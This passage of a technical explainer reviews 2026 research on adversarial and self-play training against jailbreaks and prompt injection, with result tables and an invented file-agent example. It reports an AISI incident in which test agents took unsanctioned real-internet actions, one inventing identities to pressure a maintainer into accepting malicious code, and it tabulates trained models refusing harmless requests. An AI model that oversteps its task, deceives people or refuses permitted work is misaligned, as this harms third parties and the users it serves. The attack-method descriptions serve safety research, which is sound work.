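Smaller experiments with open models gave similar results. Self-RedTeam trained on single prompts, and *Chasing Moving Targets* tested it with three automated attack methods that it had not seen. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for a method that keeps rewriting a single prompt, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for one that optimizes the prompt. It fell only from 76% to 66% for a method that plans an attack over several turns. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern but the 3-billion one did not, so it is unclear whether single-turn training carries over poorly to longer conversations.

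Microsoft compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give attack success rates on different sets of harmful prompts. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 22.0% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% |
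| Paulus and colleagues | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| GRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

With the larger attacker, GRPO training nearly eliminated successful attacks on WildGuardTest but removed only about two fifths of those on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had circulated. Microsoft suspects the cause is its attacker's narrow range of strategies. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because Microsoft took the figures for the other two from Paulus and colleagues. *Chasing Moving Targets* itself reports 22.2% on DAN for Self-RedTeam with the same base model, far below the 36.6% in the table.

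The larger attacker also produced a more cautious defender, which refused about 11% of the harmless requests instead of 1%. General ability hardly changed, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 73.5% to 73.3%. The scoring may explain some of the over-refusal. Microsoft's formula gives the attacker half the maximum reward when the defender writes a detailed, relevant and completely harmless reply to a harmful request, so the defender earns the most by saying little.

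Self-RedTeam had a different drawback. Self-play alone lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 27.2% for Qwen2.5-14B, but the model's win rate on a test of conversational quality fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding supervised training on helpful answers raised the win rate to 38.1% but also raised attack success to 37.2%.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Under Self-RedTeam's theorem, if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender is safe on every prompt, which seems to include prompts the attacker never tried. *Chasing Moving Targets* acknowledges that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

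Developers may also find it hard to tell whether training has reached an equilibrium. If the attacker never tries the disk-space request, training doesn't push the defender to handle that request differently. Both models' rewards can then level off, as they would at an equilibrium, while the failure remains. Microsoft stops training at about that point because continuing might overfit the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

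The proof assumes that an unsafe reply always scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. With the 1-point rewards described earlier, a harmful reply to a *harmless* request loses a point for the harm and gains one for not refusing. It therefore scores 0, the same as a needless refusal, so the proof does not cover it. A penalty for harm larger than the reward for answering would correct this.

*Chasing Moving Targets* also proposes adding a rule to the game that forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, and states that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which would break that rule. The proof would need a different comparison, such as a defender that answers every harmless request safely and refuses every harmful one. Such a defender can exist in theory, and the experiments test whether a real model can learn to be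 one.

### Violations with no attacker

The file agent deletes backups when a user innocently asks for more disk space. Training against prompt injections teaches an agent whose instructions to follow, but this instruction comes from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. OpenAI's attackers sometimes try to get a directory deleted, which is the same kind of harm. The defender learns to prevent that by ignoring the planted text and continuing the user's task, whereas the file agent destroys the backups by carrying out the user's task.

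This limits how much the headline improvements can achieve. The Hacker News (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. Suppose the file agent deletes backups in six of every million jobs because of planted instructions, and in one because of an ordinary request. Reducing the deletions caused by planted instructions to one sixth would cut the total from seven to two, and one of those two would involve no attacker.

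Such violations have also occurred outside invented examples, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

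In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that they did so to complete the challenge. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed further incidents on the same day. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* adds that all the frontier models AISI had recently tested for cheating did cheat.

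AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge, but agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their actions were real.

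OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that it puts further barriers around the model rather than relying on its training alone. AISI tested the models with the classifiers off, so its results mainly show how they behave without some of that protection.

The test also measures something other than resistance to prompt injection. The agents went beyond a task that AISI had set, whereas GPT-Red's attacks are designed to make a model follow somebody else's instructions. The incident is therefore evidence that a model with strong results against prompt injection can still commit serious violations of another kind, not that training against GPT-Red failed. One agent planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up. Training against GPT-Red could help a model resist such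 instructions, but it does not train the model to avoid writing them.

We also can't tell from the incident whether the training helped. Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, but the models differ in many ways besides their training against prompt injections. And one violation in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%.

### Removing a trigger or a tendency

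More generally, training against an attacker may remove the triggers it finds but leave the underlying tendency in place. Suppose the file agent treats backups as expendable whenever a disk is nearly full. An attacker might find that a planted note about a full disk makes the agent delete backups. After training, the agent ignores such notes, but it may still treat backups as expendable when a disk really is nearly full.

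*Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides evidence that training can hide a tendency in this way. It builds on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in many other situations. The paper tests three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training the model further afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it by default. Some of the resulting models never misbehaved on standard tests but did when a prompt contained cues from the bad examples.

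The remedies often made misbehaviour less frequent even when the cues were present, so they may have weakened the tendency as well as hidden it. The experiments were small and artificial, and none used self-play as a remedy. They show that a model can score perfectly on standard tests and still have the tendency, but not how often this happens after self-play.

The Self-RedTeam experiments give more direct evidence of how narrowly defenders learn. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon became almost perfectly harmless against them. On WildJailbreak, however, attacks succeeded against the Qwen2.5-14B version of this defender 50.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the original model and 37.2% for the model trained by self-play. (Both trained versions included the extra supervised training.) Training on fixed attacks therefore partly carried over to WildJailbreak, and self-play,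 where the attacker keeps changing, carried over further. But WildJailbreak also consists of attempts to get harmful help, so neither result measures how the model would behave without an attacker.

To separate the two explanations, developers would need to start with a known tendency. They could train the file agent to treat backups as expendable when space runs short, and then run self-play with an attacker that can only plant text in documents. A control version would get the same amount of training on ordinary jobs. The developers would then test both versions in four settings:

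- new attacks from the attacker used in training;
- attacks from an independent team that can adapt to the finished agent;
- ordinary requests on a nearly full disk, with no planted text;
- ordinary requests that contain incidental features of the examples that created the tendency, such as their file names or formatting.

If self-play reduced deletions only in the first setting, the agent would have learned to resist one attacker. If deletions fell in the first two, it would have learned to resist planted instructions in general. There would be good evidence that the training had weakened the tendency itself only if deletions also fell in the last two settings, where the agent faces no attacker. The developers would also need to check that the agent still frees up disk space when asked, because an agent that never deletes anything would pass all four tests.

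Testing in the last two settings would take many runs. If the control version deleted backups in 2% of ordinary jobs and self-play halved that rate, the developers would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to make the jobs look like real work, since an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently.

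## Does combining distributional robustness with adversarial examples work better than either?

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, while an attack makes the examples harder. A developer can do both at once. Several groups tried this on language models in 2026, building on continuous adversarial training or closely related methods.

### Attacking the numbers behind the words

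A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, before doing anything else with it. Searching for a harmful prompt word by word is slow because words cannot change gradually. Embeddings can, so *continuous adversarial training* (CAT), which Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, attacks the embeddings. For a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $y$ and a refusal $r$, the attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

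$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \big[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x + \delta) \big].$$

Suppose a model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.001 and the refusal 0.9. The difference in their logarithms is −6.8. A few steps of gradient ascent might change the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, which raises the difference to 1.6. The developer then updates the model to lower the difference while the perturbation is still in place.

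This adversary is stronger than a real one in that it can use perturbed embeddings, most of which correspond to no text that anybody could type. It is also weaker, because it always starts from a request the developer already has.

A model could do well in this training by refusing everything, so CAT also trains on ordinary requests. A variant called CAPO doesn't use ordinary requests. Instead, it compares the model being trained with the original model and aims for a fixed margin between the refusal and the harmful reply, so exceeding that margin doesn't improve the loss. Another variant, MixAT, combines reworded prompts with the perturbations.

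### Reweighting the attacked examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the attack alone and change how training averages the results. Their method, WARDEN, applies KL-DRO to the losses $L_1, \dots, L_B$ of the attacked examples in a batch. If $P$ gives each example equal weight, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) \le \rho} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) \big\} = \min_\theta \ \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\rho + (\lambda + \kappa) \log \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)} \Big\}.$$

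This is the dual form of the KL ball with $\kappa$ added to the temperature. The temperature $\lambda + \kappa$ never falls below $\kappa$, so the computation never divides by zero.

The slope of the right-hand expression in $\lambda$ equals $\rho$ minus the divergence of the tilted weights from equal weights. In the "optimized" version of WARDEN, a numerical solver finds the $\lambda$ at which the slope is zero, so the divergence equals the permitted radius $\rho$. If the divergence is below $\rho$ even at $\lambda = 0$, the solver sets $\lambda$ to zero. The temperature $\lambda$ therefore falls as the losses shrink. The usual radius was about 0.1 nats, which in a batch of eight would let the hardest example's weight rise from 12.5% to about 29%. In the "learned" version, $\lambda$ starts at 5 and is updated by gradient steps along with the model.

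Zhang and colleagues tested 40 harmful behaviours from HarmBench with four kinds of attack, and 40 simple harmless queries. The table compares each base method with and without WARDEN.

| Model | Base method | Version | Average attack success | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | optimized | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | optimized | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
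| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | optimized | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | optimized | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

The best result is the fall from 44.12% to 20.63% for CAPO on Mistral-7B, with almost no loss on harmless queries. With only 40 behaviours, each one changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points, but this fall is too large to come from a few behaviours. Plain harmful requests, for example, succeeded on 13 behaviours instead of 27. The improvement to MixAT on Llama-3-8B is much weaker evidence because it comes from only three behaviours under one attack.

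The version with no successful attacks refused 14 of the 40 harmless queries. Zero successes in 40 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 7% for each attack. The adaptive temperature can hardly explain the result, because the learning rate for $\lambda$ was 0.00001, so $\lambda$ would need at least about 100,000 steps to fall from 5 to 4.

A separate comparison on Mistral-7B suggests that the temperature $\lambda$ matters. The average success rate was 20.6% with the optimized $\lambda$, 36.9% with the learned one and 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5. The last result is nine points worse than plain CAPO, which is odd. A temperature of 5 should leave the weights nearly equal unless the losses are large, and nearly equal weights should give nearly the same model as CAPO. If the losses were small, the gap may just be variation between training runs.

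Robustness was highest at a radius of about 0.1 and declined at larger radii, probably because a few examples dominated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks a developer already has does not guarantee protection against very different ones.

### Generating new prompts first

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) start from that weakness in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. A model may resist an elaborate optimized attack but comply when someone rephrases the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They argue that adversarial training concentrates on small perturbations of a fixed list of prompts and neglects the many other ways to ask.

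Their method, *distributional adversarial training* (DAT), gets new prompts from a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill gaps anywhere in a text. The developer supplies a harmful reply and lets the model fill in a prompt that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies. They then ran CAT on those 1,600 prompts, minimizing

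$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\ x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x + \delta, y, r) \Big]$$

plus a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary requests.

DAT takes the maximum over perturbations of each prompt and then averages over the prompts, so despite its name, it has no adversary that chooses a distribution. Keeping the top 16 of 1,000 resembles CVaR at 1.6%, but the selection happens once, before training, so it cannot adapt as the model changes.

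The next table gives attack success rates on 100 other behaviours for Llama3-8B. GCG uses the model's gradients to optimize a string of text, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt, and Best-of-N tries 1,000 random scramblings of the prompt. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a behaviour as broken if at least one attack succeeded, and plain repetition of the request counts as an attack.

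| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The clearest evidence that perturbations and generated prompts complement each other comes from comparing training on each alone with training on both. The model trained only on perturbations was still vulnerable to inpainting, and the one trained only on generated prompts was still vulnerable to random scrambling. In both cases, some attack broke 88% of behaviours, compared with 36% when training used both.

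But DAT's lead over the other methods comes almost entirely from inpainting, which also produced its training prompts, though for different behaviours. On GCG, DAT did slightly worse than CAT.

Training on 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. (The rate for 16 prompts is 32% in the main comparison, perhaps because that model was tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests.) The choice of prompts mattered at least as much. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 *least* effective prompts of each 1,000, inpainting succeeded on 61% of behaviours, a higher rate than with a single good prompt.

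### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let $M$ be the largest possible size of the loss, and let $\varepsilon$ be the generator's average error in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the real distribution give to any set of prompts. Then

$$\big| R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta) \big| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

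where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average loss on generated prompts and $R_{\text{pop}}$ the average on real ones. Both averages cover only prompts that come with a harmful reply. That makes the real distribution similar to Taylor's risk distribution, and a request that is one in a million in ordinary traffic may be much more common in it.

A prompt could be one in a million even there. With $M = 1$ and an excellent generator whose error is 1%, the bound is 0.02, but complete failure on that prompt adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss, 20,000 times less. Only an error below one in a million guarantees that the generator ever writes the prompt. Taylor's "grain of truth" avoids this problem because it limits the *ratio* between the real and guessed probabilities of each risky input, whereas total variation limits only the absolute difference.

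The filter keeps the top 1.6% of a generator's output, which produces a distribution that differs from the original by 0.984 in total variation, where 1 is the maximum. If the generator's unfiltered output closely matches real prompts, the filtered prompts that DAT trains on therefore cannot. The experiments with good and poor prompts suggest that the filter is useful, but the theorem does not explain why.

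### Recovering after an unsafe start

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) retested the published DAT models with a stronger version of PAIR. This attack broke 38% of behaviours on Llama and 35% on Qwen2.5-14B, up from 8% and 0% in the original tests. The share of behaviours broken by at least one attack rose from 36% to 47% on Llama and from 18% to 44% on Qwen.

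They also found that the DAT model's refusals were shallow. When they asked the Qwen version harmful questions 100,000 times, 99.7% of its replies were identical. When they forced it to begin its reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, its direct refusals disappeared, and it mostly broke off or repeated itself. They attribute this to training towards a fixed refusal, because the loss then depends only on the model's predictions for the words of that refusal. Two models can therefore have the same training loss even if one always stops complying after "Sure, here is" and the other never does.

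Their remedy uses two copies of the model. The student receives the attacked request and writes a reply. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the request without the attack, along with the student's partial reply, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns how to continue from its own partial bad answers. If $K$ is the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions over continuations from some point, their chances of still refusing differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, or 10 percentage points for $K = 0.02$. The loss used in practice only approximates $K$, so a low loss does not guarantee a small $K$. The method also needs a teacher that reliably switches to refusing partway through a bad answer.

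At least one attack succeeded for 14% of behaviours on Qwen after five rounds of training, and for 8% on Llama after seven. The trained Qwen model also recovered more often than DAT after a compliant opening. When the opening promised a script for tracking people, the model finished the sentence and added "Just kidding, that's illegal". On Llama, however, DAT refused more often after eight forced tokens (16% compared with 6%), and both models complied 9% of the time, so better recovery probably does not explain the gain on Llama. The tests used the same kinds of attack as the training, so the low success rates may not hold against a new kind.

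### Attacks that differ from one another

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) perturb the model's internal activations instead of its embeddings. Earlier methods push the activations towards one fixed harmful reply, so the model trains against much the same failure each time. Chen and colleagues learn up to 512 directions at once. If $c_k$ is the average change that direction $k$ causes in a later layer, they maximize the *nuclear norm* of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$, which is the sum of its singular values. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so the objective rewards attacks that are strong and differ from each other. Some of the learned directions made the model answer in other languages, and others produced role-play or code.

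This helped most against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code. The average harmfulness score on Qwen2.5-7B was 6.3 out of 100, compared with 19.4 for DAT and 23.3 for the original model. Against TAP, an attack that searches through a tree of rewritten prompts, the difference from DAT was only about one point.

Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked much better than a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. The result fits that view, but there was no control with 64 *similar* directions, so some of the benefit could come simply from using more than one direction.

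### The cost in refusals

Most of these methods make models refuse more harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and OR-Bench has similar prompts. The table gives the share of harmless requests each model answered.

| Training | Model | Test | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT with learned WARDEN | Llama-3-8B | 40 simple queries | 100% | 65% |
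| DAT | Llama-3-8B | XSTest | 66% | 46% |
| Self-distillation | Llama-3-8B | XSTest | 80% | 44% |
| Self-distillation | Qwen2.5-14B | XSTest | 84% | 31% |
| Varied internal attacks | Llama-3-8B | OR-Bench | 90% | 80% |
| Varied internal attacks | Qwen2.5-7B | OR-Bench | 94% | 88% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Even the original Llama model scores 66% on XSTest in one paper and 80% in another, presumably because the grading differs. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts outside their test set, so their model had already seen similar harmless requests.

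General ability tests do not show this drawback. Self-distillation lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by less than a point but its XSTest score by 53 points. Surface cues seem to trigger the refusals. Of the questions that use a violent word in a harmless sense, the original Qwen model refused 8%, DAT 20% and the self-distilled model 68%, although each figure comes from only 25 prompts. In some of those refusals, the model still answered the question. A file agent with the same tendency might refuse harmless requests that contain the word "delete".

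Training on harmless requests prevents the worst over-refusal. In one round of self-distillation on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts when training included such requests and none when it did not.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspect that models refuse ambiguous requests because they never think through what a harmful answer would involve. For harmful prompts, they reward a small model for harmful reasoning, up to a limit, and separately for a safe final answer. They keep the rewards separate because, with one combined score, the reasoning either became far too harmful or stopped exploring.

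The resulting model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on the final answer alone. It was also safer when an attacker supplied the first sentences of its reasoning. The combined measure is a quadratic mean, which favours uneven results. A model with 100% safety and 80% helpfulness scores 0.906, more than one with 90% on both. The training also deliberately fills the model's reasoning with signs of danger, which developers who monitor reasoning for such signs would object to.

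### A combined procedure for the file agent

None of these methods estimates how often a failure will occur in ordinary use or weighs one kind of harm against another. Based on earlier parts of the argument, a longer procedure would be to search, confirm, estimate, assign severity, reweight, retrain and test. Akhondzadeh and colleagues come closest to this procedure. In every round, they make about 228,000 attack attempts, have a judge pick out the successes, train on them and attack again. The figures below and the rest of the file agent's history are invented.

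The company runs an attacker model and a prompt generator against copies of file systems for a week. This adds requests that are missing from the training data, but only those that the two tools generate. They report 80 apparent violations. A judge that compares all the files before and after each job, not just the free space, confirms 50 of them, so the agent is not trained on the other 30.

The developers then use variations of each confirmed request, together with the logs, to estimate how often each failure occurs. They again estimate that plain requests for disk space cause one deletion per million requests, with the agent deleting backups on 2% of the dangerous kind. A string of garbled text makes it delete backups 90% of the time but appears nowhere in three million logged requests, so the developers can conclude only that such text causes at most about 0.9 deletions per million requests.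 These estimates will be wrong if users phrase things differently from the developers, and they don't account for somebody sending the garbled text on purpose.

Next, the company gives each kind of failure a severity.

| Failure | Confirmed cases | Violations per million requests | Severity | Share of cases | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups deleted after a plain request | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 4% | 50% |
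| Backups deleted after garbled text | 30 | up to 0.9 | 1,000 | 60% | up to 45% |
| Files moved to the wrong folder | 18 | 100 | 1 | 36% | 5% |

Without the two middle steps, training would mostly teach the agent to resist garbled text, because the attackers found that easiest. Weighting by expected harm gives the plain request half the weight. Because these weights are proportional to harm, mistakes in the severity scores matter less than they would under an exponential tilt. If the company had scored a deletion at 100 instead of 1,000, the plain request would still get 34% of the weight.

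Within each row, a KL-DRO layer like WARDEN can shift weight towards the variations that the agent handles worst. The layer then uses the loss only to weight versions of the same failure, which are about equally severe. Someone should still check the highest-loss variations for wrong target answers.

During retraining, failures might make up a tenth of each batch. The rest would be ordinary jobs, including many where deleting files is right, such as emptying the recycle bin. Some runs could start after the agent has already selected the backup folder, so that it practises stopping there. The agent may still learn to recognize the developers' phrasing, or to avoid storage jobs altogether.

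The last step is meant to detect both problems. A team that had no part in the training attacks the new agent, and the developers also try 300 new versions of the plain request. If none leads to a deletion, they can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate on such requests is at most 1%. The earlier rate was 2%, so this shows only that the rate has fallen by at least half. To show that it had fallen tenfold, to 0.2%, they would need 1,500 runs without a deletion.

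The developers must also run legitimate clean-up jobs. Suppose the agent used to complete 98% of storage jobs and now completes 90%. At 10,000 jobs a month, this leaves 800 more users with a full disk and prevents at most one deletion after a plain request. If an unfinished job has a severity of 1, like a misplaced file, this adds 800 points of harm and prevents at most 1,000, so the company might reasonably try again with more harmless examples. If it had trained on anything the last team of attackers found, it would also need a new team for the next round.
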